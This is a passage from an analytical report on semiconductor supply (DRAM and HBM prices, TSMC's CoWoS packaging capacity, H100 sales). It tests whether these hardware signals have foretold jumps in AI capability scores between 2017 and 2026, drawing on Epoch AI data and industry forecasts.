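During the shortage, the price of ordinary DRAM rose before the price of HBM. Cloud companies also need ordinary DRAM for the servers that run AI agents, and its price rose so fast that by late 2025 Samsung was reportedly moving some HBM production back to it. In the second quarter of 2026, HBM was cheaper than a year before, according to Counterpoint figures in GamesBeat. In the third quarter, HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell. HBM prices lagged partly because contracts fixed them in advance. By December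 2025, before most of the surge, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. TrendForce now expects HBM4, the newest generation, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, compared with an average of $1.90 for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026.

### When the new fabs open

| Plant | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Micron, first Idaho fab | mid-2027 |
| SK hynix, first Yongin fab | fourth quarter of 2027 |
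| Micron, Hiroshima | 2028 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek line 5 | 2028 |
| Micron, second Idaho fab | end of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | 2030 |

Micron gave its American dates in December 2025, when it also moved up the first Idaho fab, previously due in the second half of 2027. Tom's Hardware reported the Hiroshima date. Samsung said in November 2025 that it would resume work at Pyeongtaek, targeting 2028. The Yongin date comes from 이 (2026), *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*, a Korean newspaper report of 16 November. At that time, the fab's first phase was 85% complete and SK hynix planned to open the first cleanroom in February 2027.

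The two fabs due in 2027 were planned before the shortage. Micron announced its Idaho fab in September 2022, and SK hynix broke ground at Yongin in February 2025, eight months before TrendForce raised its price forecast. The makers' response to the shortage came later. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company brought forward the timeline for the whole Yongin site and warned that even this would not meet the demand it expected. In August its board approved 54.3 trillion won ($38 billion), to be spent through 2031, for Yongin's second phase and another fab, M17 in Cheongju, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026). If a glut comes, it will therefore most likely be at the end of the decade, when plants that the makers approved at the top of the market start to produce.

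### How much more memory a high price brings

In December 2025 Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more bits in 2026 than in 2025. It could meet only 55–60% of its main customers' demand, so it had a strong incentive to produce more. It expected most of its growth to come from a newer manufacturing process that fits more memory on each wafer, which a maker can introduce without a new building.

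For the price, Pant (2026), in *Forecast*, a Gartner market study from March, expected a rise of 125% in 2026. That gives a first estimate of the one-year supply elasticity:

20% ÷ 125% = 0.16

Pant was less optimistic about output. A 125% price rise and 151% revenue growth imply only about 12% more bits, which would put the price elasticity of supply at 0.09.

That price forecast is now out of date. According to TrendForce and Counterpoint, DRAM makers took in about $444 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than Pant's growth rate implied for the whole year. A better estimate uses the year to the third quarter, when revenue rose 4.69-fold. If makers shipped 20% more bits, the average price rose about 3.9-fold, or by 290%, and the elasticity was 0.07. If they shipped 12% more, it was 0.04. The price rise looks about right. It implies that DRAM cost about $0.49 per gigabit a year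 earlier, close to the $0.50 implied by Counterpoint's price of $255 for a 64-gigabyte server module in that quarter.

Even these figures are too high, because some of the extra output would have come anyway. Micron estimated that DRAM demand grew by a percentage in the low 20s in 2025, so 20% growth in 2026 was no faster than normal. If normal growth is 20%, the price rise produced no extra output within the year, and if normal growth is 15%, the elasticity is about 0.02. The elasticity in the cobweb example was 0.8 after one period, but a period there is the time it takes to build a fab.

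Quarterly figures also show that prices rose much faster than shipments. Samsung's prices rose 40% at the end of 2025 while its shipments grew by a few per cent, and Micron's price rose 17% while its shipments fell by about 4%.

AI companies could still get much more memory by taking it from phone and PC makers. Pant expected shortages to destroy 7% of phone and PC demand for memory in 2026, and servers to take 38% of all bits. If servers' share had been 33% the year before (an invented figure) and total output grew 12%, servers would have received 29% more memory. Micron closed Crucial, its consumer brand, to free supply for larger customers, and by the third quarter of 2026 phone and PC shipments were down about 20%, TechRadar reports. So the supply of memory to AI responds to price much more than the total supply does, at least until there is little left to divert from phones and PCs.

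### Whether memory prices foretell AI jumps

Memory chips have boomed three times since 2016. A boom counts as a warning only if a capability jump follows within a little over a year, which allows time to produce and install the chips and train models on them. Epoch's trend line begins in September 2024, so the judgement for the two older booms is based on well-known models.

| Boom | Main source of demand | Capability jump within the deadline | Score |
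|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | phones and cloud servers | none from larger compute | false alarm |
| 2020–21 | PCs and servers for home working | none | false alarm |
| 2025–26 | AI servers | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026; Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | hit |

The score for 2017–18 is open to challenge because Google's language model BERT set records on a range of tests in October 2018, just after memory prices peaked. The timing was a coincidence, so BERT should not count as a hit. Google trained the larger version in about four days on 64 chips, which no memory shortage or surplus could have affected.

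The 2020–21 boom is harder to reconcile with the use of memory prices as a warning signal. OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the largest AI advances of the decade, in March 2023, when memory prices had peaked about 20 months earlier and were still falling. Prices reached their low that September, when AI companies were already competing for Nvidia's H100 chips. AI servers were then too small a part of the memory market to outweigh the slump in phones and PCs, so memory prices gave no warning of GPT-4 and did not reflect the rush for AI chips that followed.

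That leaves one hit in three, and the timing weakens it. Counting from 29 October 2025, the warning time was a little over five months for Claude Mythos Preview and just over 12 for Claude Fable 5.2. Packaging to shipment takes eight weeks and a short training run takes three months, so a model using memory delivered on the day of the forecast could have finished its main training in late March 2026 at the earliest. Installation, post-training and testing would have taken more time. Anthropic therefore almost certainly trained Mythos Preview on chips that already existed when the price signal came. Fable 5.2 came late enough to have used newer chips, but the price is not evidence that it did.

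Memory prices in this boom lagged AI demand. In May 2025 Nvidia began negotiating for its 2026 supply of HBM and got prices well below those of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. AI spending was already rising quickly, with the eight largest cloud companies on their way to raising investment by 65% that year. The market tightened only in the third quarter, after cloud companies had installed more AI servers than expected and started stocking up on ordinary DRAM. Memory prices are thus a late sign of orders that buyers placed months before.

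Some of that demand also came from the use of existing models. Counterpoint's Brady Wang attributes the surge in ordinary DRAM to agentic AI. These models carry out long tasks by themselves, which keeps many general-purpose servers busy. If he is right, the price partly reflects an earlier gain in capability and is weak evidence about the next one.

High memory prices also distort another signal, the cloud companies' investment budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that these would grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If the 2025 budget is 100, spending on everything except memory would be about 105 in 2026 and 95 in 2027, a fall of roughly 9% in a year when the total rises by half. Anyone who used the total budget to estimate growth in computing power would therefore get far too high a figure.

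Large purchase agreements gave earlier notice than prices did. In October 2025 Samsung and SK hynix signed preliminary deals to supply OpenAI's Stargate data centres, whose demand could reach 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, perhaps 40% of world output. The deals were reported before TrendForce raised its forecast, and the reports named the buyer. But a preliminary deal doesn't commit anyone to a delivery date, and the memory could just as easily go into servers that answer users' questions as into a training cluster.

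## The packaging shortage, 2023–2026

An AI chip's logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) must be packaged together before the chip can be used. TSMC does most of this packaging with its CoWoS process, and demand has exceeded supply since 2023. Packaging happens only about eight weeks before a chip ships, so packaging capacity should indicate the coming supply of AI chips more directly than new fabs or memory prices do.

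### What CoWoS does

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate, which is also the order of assembly. In the CoWoS-S version, TSMC starts with a wafer of interposers, thin pieces of silicon with very fine wiring and vertical connections running through them. It places logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer and bonds them with tiny solder bumps. It then fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections, and cuts the wafer into pieces. Each piece is mounted on a substrate, a small circuit board that brings in power and connects the package to the rest of the server.

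Each HBM stack exchanges data with the processor over a thousand or more parallel connections, too many for an ordinary circuit board to carry in so small a space. AI processors use this link and have no connections for ordinary memory, so they have no memory to work with, and cannot ship, until they are packaged with HBM.

TSMC's capacity is counted in wafers, and the number of chips per wafer falls as packages grow. Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimetres. 张 reports that TSMC is mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing versions of nine and fourteen reticles. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 82 reticles, so it can hold at most 16 packages of the first size, nine of the second or five of the third, and fewer in practice because rectangles do not fill a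 circle.

### Ninefold growth in three years

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI took the year-end figures for 2023 to 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce. The estimate for 2026 comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

| End of year | Wafers a month | Midpoint | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | |
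| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (estimate) | 120,000–140,000 | 130,000 | 1.9× |

The growth factors are approximate because they use the midpoints of ranges. With the endpoints instead, growth in 2024 could have been anything from 2.2× to 3.1×. Over the three years, capacity grew about ninefold, or 2.1× a year.

Logic grew far more slowly than packaging. In May 2026 TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold over the five years. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst quoted the company's figure for 5- and 3-nanometre wafers over the same period as 25% a year, or about threefold.

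Packaging growth will probably slow. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a 2027 figure 1.5 times the 2026 midpoint. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports a plan for 260,000 wafers by 2028, 1.3 times the 2027 figure.

### How Epoch AI located the bottleneck

Epoch AI estimated the share of the world's supply of each component that went into the AI chips of 2025. It looked at the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, and inferred the number of chips they sold from revenue and estimated prices. For Nvidia and AMD it added the growth in inventory, because half-finished chips have already used components. It then calculated the wafers and memory these chips required, using die sizes, yields and the number of packages per CoWoS wafer, and divided the totals by world supply.

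| Component | Supply available for 2025's chips | Basis of the supply estimate | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3–5 nm) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | TSMC's revenue and wafer prices | about 12% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | Micron's market estimates | over 90% |
| CoWoS | 580,000–625,000 wafers | the year-end capacities above | over 90% |

Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch gave each one a range, drew values from the ranges at random many times, and reported the median result.

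To get 20% more chips, the four designers would have needed another 2.4% of the world's advanced logic wafers and another 18% of its CoWoS capacity. TSMC could have taken the wafers from the 88% that went into phones, PCs and other products, but less than 10% of CoWoS capacity was left. The extra wafers could not have become AI chips without more packaging and memory.

The CoWoS share is better evidence of a shortage than the HBM share because Epoch measured CoWoS use against capacity, so unused capacity would have lowered the share. Epoch measured HBM against the value of HBM sold. Little besides AI chips uses HBM, so the designers' share would be high even in a glut. Micron's sold-out order book is better evidence that HBM was scarce.

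Epoch lists several other weaknesses. Companies report revenue by business segment, so the chip numbers are estimates, as are many of the technical specifications. Epoch also left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, which probably understates their use of components. If CoWoS capacity were 10% higher than estimated, a 90% share would fall to 82%, but no plausible error would close the gap between 12% and 90%.

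TSMC had described the same imbalance two years earlier. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on 20 July, chief executive C.C. Wei said the company could easily make enough logic for AI but could hardly meet demand for CoWoS. By 2026 logic was short as well. In January, TSMC's managers named wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) found all three in short supply. Epoch's result therefore holds for 2025 but should not be applied to later years.

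### Why packaging could expand so fast

The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a logic die, so a packaging line can use older equipment and needs no EUV machines. TechSpot names GPTC and Scientech as likely suppliers to TSMC. Both companies make wet-process tools, which treat wafers with liquid chemicals. Such equipment used to arrive three to six months after an order and now takes six to eight months, according to 金融界's *AI需求致封测产能紧张，台积电拟上调CoWoS封装报价最高20%* (2026), a Chinese digest of newswire reports.

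TSMC also saved construction time by buying a display-panel factory in Tainan in August 2024. Chen and Shen expected the factory to add a good deal of capacity (*TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*). TrendForce (2024) reported that small-scale production would start there by the end of 2025, about 16 months after the purchase. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than 50 months from announcement to volume production.

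Outside packaging firms are also adding capacity. TrendForce's June 2026 article put their additions at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000. SemiMedia names SPIL and Amkor among the firms gaining orders, along with Intel, whose EMIB process joins dies with small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Wei welcomed these rivals in July 2026 because every chip they package is likely to contain a logic die sold by TSMC.

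TSMC nevertheless fell behind because it underestimated demand. In July 2023 AI processors for servers brought in about 6% of its revenue, and it expected that business to grow by nearly 50% a year. By January 2026 it had raised its growth forecast to the mid to high 50s, and that July Wei said even this was too low. He has reason to be careful, because he said that each customer gives him an honest figure for what it needs, but "put all the truth together, it's not a truth". TSMC therefore checks how far along its customers' data centres are, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

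### The gap since June 2026

TrendForce's June article cited investors who expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. If the gap means the share of demand that goes unmet, this forecast was optimistic in assuming that demand would grow more slowly than supply. Suppose customers wanted 100 units in June and got 80. At 1.9× a year, supply would reach about 109 by December. The gap would shrink to 10% only if demand rose no more than 21% in those six months, to 121. If demand grew as fast as supply, the gap would stay at 20%.

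Reports since then give little sign that the shortage is narrowing. In July Wei said packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that the outside firms were still expanding to help. CoWoS remained short in September, and in October equipment suppliers were struggling to raise their own output. Server processors and custom chips now compete with AI processors for the same lines, according to 金融界. The forecast runs to the end of December and could still prove right, but TSMC was wrong in July 2023, when Wei expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024.

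### More capacity with little change in price

Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC would not raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026) cited a newspaper report of much smaller increases. TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by as much as 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, but has not confirmed this.

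Dividing the 86% growth in capacity during 2026 by a 20% price rise gives a one-year supply elasticity of about 4.3, compared with 0.07 or less for memory. This figure is only a rough guide, because the price rise came after the growth and so cannot have caused it. TSMC expands when its customers show it large, credible orders. Over a few months the elasticity is close to zero, since new equipment takes at least half a year to arrive.

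### How good the forecasts were

TSMC's orders to equipment makers become known early. In October 2024, TechPowerUp reported that TSMC had already ordered equipment for 2026 and that suppliers' 2025 delivery schedules were essentially full. TechSpot's forecast from the same month drew on these orders. The other forecasts below come from Chen and Shen, TrendForce's December 2024 article, the hardware site Wccftech and the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Errors are measured against the midpoints in the capacity table, and the last column converts them into months of growth at 1.9× a year.

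| Published | Source | Year forecast | Wafers a month | Error | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 2025 | 60,000 | −14% | 3 too low |
| October 2024 | TechSpot | 2025 | 80,000 | +14% | 3 too high |
| 2024 | Wccftech | 2025 | 90,000 | +29% | 5 too high |
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 2026 | 70,000–80,000 | −42% | 11 too low |
| October 2024 | TechSpot | 2026 | 140,000–150,000 | +12% | 2 too high |
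| 2024 | Wccftech | 2026 | 130,000 | 0% | 0 |
| December 2024 | TrendForce | 2026 | 90,000 | −31% | 7 too low |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 2026 | 88,000 | −32% | 8 too low |

The figure for 2026 is an estimate, so the last five errors could change. Forecasts for 2025 were wrong by three to five months, while those for 2026 ranged from exactly right to 11 months too low. Later forecasts were no better. DIGITIMES, writing in June 2025, missed by more than TechSpot had eight months earlier, because it expected Nvidia's shipments of high-end chips to slow. The October 2024 forecast for 2026 was probably accurate because it relied on equipment orders, which commit TSMC to spending money, rather than on expected demand. Banks also had to raise their forecasts. According to Tiger Brokers' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*, Morgan Stanley increased its figure for 2026 from 100,000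 to at least 120,000–130,000 after TSMC decided to make more 3-nanometre wafers.

Capacity plans gave about a year's notice of chip volume. In October 2024 TSMC said it would double CoWoS capacity in 2025, and the average of the year-end figures did roughly double, from 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 to about 54,000. Chip volume also tracks computing power fairly well. Packaging capacity grew 1.9× a year, which accounts for most of the 2.5× yearly growth in the computing power of new chips. More computing power per packaged wafer would account for the other 1.3×.

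TSMC's statement gave longer notice of a new model. Chips packaged at the end of 2025 shipped around the end of February 2026, and a three-month training run on them could have finished in late May, 19 months after the statement. But capacity grew at about the same rate in 2025 and 2026, so the plans gave no warning of a jump.

Total packaging capacity also doesn't show which customers get the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. TSMC's packaging capacity grows 1.9× a year, or only about 17% a quarter. Most of the extra TPUs must therefore have come from capacity that other customers would have used, from outside packaging firms or from stock, and a forecast of TSMC's total capacity would not have shown any of these.

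## The H100 wave, 2022–2025: how long chips took to become better models

Nvidia's H100, which analysts now use as the standard for comparing AI chips, was the best-known product of TSMC's overstretched packaging lines in 2023. It brought the sharpest surge in Epoch AI's record of AI chip sales. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since. This departure from trend counts as a signal, so if chip supply predicts capability, much better models should have followed.

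### From announcement to volume

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and promised the first systems for the third quarter. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, reported in September that the chip was in full production but that the first systems would miss that date, reaching customers in October with a slower plug-in version. Servers with the faster version would follow later in the year, and Nvidia's own servers in early 2023. NVIDIA's *Keynote Wrap-Up*, from the same event, listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the first companies that would rent out H100s, starting in 2023.

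The H100 replaced the A100, which Nvidia had shipped since June 2020. On the 8-bit measure that defines an H100-equivalent, one H100 equals about 3.2 A100s. By January 2023 Nvidia was already earning much more from the H100 than from the A100, but shipping it in large volumes took longer. The table compares Epoch AI's sales estimates with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as published in September 2026. The middle column adds Epoch's figures for Nvidia and Google, the only two designers its data cover for the whole period.

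| Quarter | H100s sold | All Nvidia and Google AI chips sold, in H100-equivalents | Best ECI score at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 32,000 | 91,000 | not scored |
| Q1 2023 | 57,000 | 117,000 | 126.2 |
| Q2 2023 | 151,000 | 245,000 | 126.2 |
| Q3 2023 | 260,000 | 394,000 | 126.2 |
| Q4 2023 | 422,000 | 534,000 | 126.2 |
| Q1 2024 | 551,000 | 693,000 | 126.5 |
| Q2 2024 | 649,000 | 824,000 | 130.0 |

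The H100 figures for 2024 include the H200, a version with more memory. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, sales rose 5.9-fold, and the H100 accounted for 88% of the increase. The true growth was slightly lower, because the data leave out Google's chips for October 2022. Juniewicz and You round the 5.9 to 6× in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Nobody outside Nvidia has counted these chips, and Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2023 has a 90% range of 356,000 to 501,000 H100s. Epoch's total is about right, though its quarterly figures are less certain. Its method gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold outside China by October 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million.

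Most of the growth came from customers spending more. Epoch AI prices an A100 at about $12,000 and an H100 in 2023 at about $31,000, so buyers got 3.2 times the computing power for 2.6 times the money, or only about a quarter more per dollar. Epoch places the surge after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This order is a problem for using chip sales as a warning, since customers rushed to buy H100s after capability had already jumped.

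Epoch notes reports of a widespread H100 shortage in 2023, caused partly by a lack of packaging capacity. Sales of the older A100 rose slightly between the first and second quarters of that year, from about 59,000 to 64,000. Some buyers may have taken the A100 because they did not want to wait for an H100.

Outsiders first learned of the surge from TSMC's packaging warning in July 2023. Then, on 21 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $18.1 billion, up more than 200% in a year and well above its forecast of $16 billion, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023).

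### Fifteen months of small gains

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 but had finished training it in August 2022, two months before the first H100 systems shipped. OpenAI has not disclosed which chips it used, but given the dates, they were almost certainly A100s. The largest jump of the period therefore came from hardware that Nvidia had launched almost three years before GPT-4's release.

GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first model to beat it, by 0.3 points, on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o then each raised the best score by a little over a point, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 on 20 June 2024. The best score had risen 3.8 points in 15 months, or about 3 points a year. In roughly the same period, the number of H100-equivalents that Nvidia and Google had sold since the start of 2022 grew nearly eightfold, from 0.4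 million to 3.1 million.

GPT-4's score is uncertain because few of the benchmarks in the index are as old as the model. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain over GPT-4 would be 9.2 points at the bottom of that range, and there would be no gain at the top. GPT-4's run in first place on the index, which Bogaart and colleagues call a record, also suggests slow progress. It lasted about a year, whereas after Claude 3 Opus took the lead, the median model kept first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder.

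The gains were small partly because GPT-4 was unusually good when it came out. It scored about three points above Epoch's trend line for the best non-reasoning models of 2023 and 2024, which is six months of progress at that line's slope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about one point below the line. Progress may have been steadier than the first and last scores make it look, but it was certainly not faster than usual.

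The extra chips may have done more for GPT-4's rivals. Between February and July 2024, four other developers passed GPT-4's score: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta released its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024 with a score of 129.0, a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had trained the model on about 16,000 H100s, less than 1% of those Nvidia had sold by then. Also in July, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that scored 126.9. Developers had learned to match GPT-4 at much lower cost, which an index of the best model's score does not measure.

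### Clusters, then training runs

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a lag of one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its operation. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. The lag from sale to operation can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may record the revenue when a chip goes to a server maker.

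The next delay is training. In *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, Alderson (2025) estimates that a training run finishes six months or more after its chips are switched on, and concludes that new models reflect the hardware of about a year earlier. This is one software developer's estimate, but it fits the known cases. A chip sold in mid-November 2023 would have been running between February and May 2024, and a training run on it would have ended between August and November at the earliest. Post-training and testing would push the release to late 2024 or into 2025.

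xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went through these steps about as quickly as anyone has. By its own account, it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days in 2024. It saved time by moving into an empty factory. Those chips equalled about 15% of all the H100s sold in the second quarter of that year. xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus and presented it in February 2025, roughly seven months after the site started up. Developers got access on 9 April, the release date that Epoch uses.

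Grok 3 scored 139.1. Epoch's line for models without reasoning, extended to April, would have been at about 136.3, so Grok 3 was almost three points, or five months, ahead of it. But although it came from the fastest large H100 project on record, Grok 3 was behind the leaders from its first day. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had scored 142.7 the previous December, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 in March.

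Few developers could concentrate chips as xAI did. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Chip sales grew more than twice as fast in 2023, so many of the additional chips must have gone into other machines.

OpenAI, whose products had set off the rush, had only a small part of the new supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity the company disclosed.

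| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Epoch's estimate in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

Nvidia and Google sold about a million H100-equivalents between the start of 2022 and the end of September 2023. If those chips took three months to install, OpenAI was using about a tenth of them at the end of 2023. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, after the industry's year of sixfold growth had ended. Most of its 2024 spending on research and training went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produce a model.

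### How long a chip stays in use

A chip's launch date might still serve as a rough guide to when the chip will matter. Epoch AI has measured the lifespan of chip designs, which it defines as the time from a design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest at the time of publication.

Epoch matched 149 frontier models to 14 chip designs, then excluded any design used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again. Among recent designs, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next were shorter than seven months. The five remaining designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years.

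Five chip designs are a small sample, and Epoch could not identify the chip used for some frontier models. It judged that nine of those models could affect the result. Epoch also measures the time to a model's publication, which comes weeks or months after training ends, so its figures are slightly too long.

If the H100 follows the recent pattern, counting from October 2022, its last frontier model should appear around September 2026, with extremes of early 2025 and spring 2027. That range is too wide to help date a jump in capability. The study also omits when developers first use a new chip for a frontier model, which is the date a forecaster would most like to know.

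The long lifespan explains why a new chip changes the total so gradually. Developers keep using their old chips and add new ones over several years. Half of all the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold by the end of 2024 shipped after about May of that year, more than a year and a half after the first shipments. Chip sales in 2024 also could not have shown that xAI's Colossus cluster would later serve a rival. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the cluster's entire first site, which by then had about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

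### Enough chips for every user

After training a larger model, a company still has to run it for its customers. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, argued in late 2025 that this step takes the longest. He estimated that cloud companies offer a new system 6 to 9 months after its first deliveries, and that it takes another 12 to 18 months to install enough of them for a large user base, for a total of 18 to 27 months.

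His reasoning depends on memory capacity. A large model has to fit in the memory of a group of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine, or it becomes slow and expensive to run. An H100 server is one such group and has about 0.6 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's GB200 rack, which joins 72 chips of the next generation, Blackwell, has 14 terabytes. Until a company has enough racks for all its users, its main model must be small enough for the older servers.

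Nvidia had planned the GB200 for 2024, but cloud companies first offered meaningful access around spring 2025. Nesov therefore expected it to support larger flagship models only in 2026, possibly late in the year. He cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI needed 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity to serve its users in September 2025, more than the new GB200 racks could provide. He inferred from this that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 as a smaller model for H100-era servers.

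OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Epoch's figures support it only in part. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and used about half of it, a little under one gigawatt, to serve users. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on further capacity that may have added 25% to the 1.9 gigawatts, so a total of 1.4 gigawatts for serving users is plausible. But Epoch estimates that Blackwell chips supplied most of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025, only about nine months after cloud access began, so Nesov's 12 to 18 months may be too long for the best-funded buyers.

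Nesov's lags would put cloud access to the H100 between April and July 2023 and wide deployment between April 2024 and January 2025. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model until then, came out on 27 February 2025, a month after that window ended. This lends the estimate some support, although Nesov knew the H100's history when he chose his numbers.

GPT-4.5 is also an example of a large model released before there was enough hardware to serve it. It scored 137.6, below o1, and was very expensive to run. Nesov thinks it would have been fast and affordable on GB200 racks, but OpenAI did not yet have enough of them. In April 2025 OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5, and in July it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API.

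### Scoring the wave

Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both presented in February 2025, were probably the first models much larger than GPT-4 to be trained on H100s. xAI has said it used H100s for Grok 3, but their use for GPT-4.5 is inferred from the date. The warning time depends on which public event an observer takes as the signal.

| Signal | Became public | Warning time to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia announces the H100 | March 2022 | 35 months |
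| Nvidia reports full production | September 2022 | 29 months |
| TSMC reports a packaging shortage | July 2023 | 19 months |
| Nvidia reports that revenue has tripled | November 2023 | 15 months |

These are long warnings of larger models, but they count as a false alarm for a jump in capability. GPT-4.5 scored about two points above Epoch's line for models without reasoning, which put it four months ahead, but its 90% interval of 134.9 to 139.4 includes the line. Grok 3 was somewhat further above the line, but by then both models were well below the best reasoning models.

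The deadline doesn't make the signal useful either. Chips sold in the third quarter of 2023 were running by about March 2024. A nine-month training run on them would have ended by December 2024, which puts the deadline for a release in early 2025. Someone who expected a prompt jump when TSMC reported its shortage in July 2023 would have seen the index rise only slowly for 14 months.

The index did start to climb much faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That rise falls inside the deadline, and OpenAI presumably trained those models on H100s, but it supports the signal only if the new chips, rather than the new training method, produced the gain.

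## Reasoning models and China's smaller chip supply, 2024–2026

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. It had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, a developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, has it write many attempts at each, and adjusts its parameters to make the reasoning behind correct attempts more likely.

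A reasoning model also uses more computing power each time someone asks it a question, because it writes out its reasoning first. A hypothetical model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer produces 26 times as much text as one that answers directly, and costs roughly 26 times as much to run. The formula for effective training compute captures only part of the shift to reasoning models, because its efficiency term rises with better training methods but it has no term for computing power spent on answering.

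### From 6 points a year to 14

Before o1, the highest ECI score was 130.0. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 and the full o1 scored 142.7, so the record rose 12.7 points in six months after rising only 3.8 in the previous 15 months. The full o1 then held first place for a little over three months, which Epoch AI calls the second-longest lead, after GPT-4's.

Epoch AI measured the change by fitting one straight line of score against release date for models without reasoning and another for reasoning models. Each line uses only models that set a record for their group when they came out. The line for models without reasoning rises 6 points a year and is based on ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and is based on thirteen, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch counted every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning,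 except seven that it listed by name, and every later model as reasoning.

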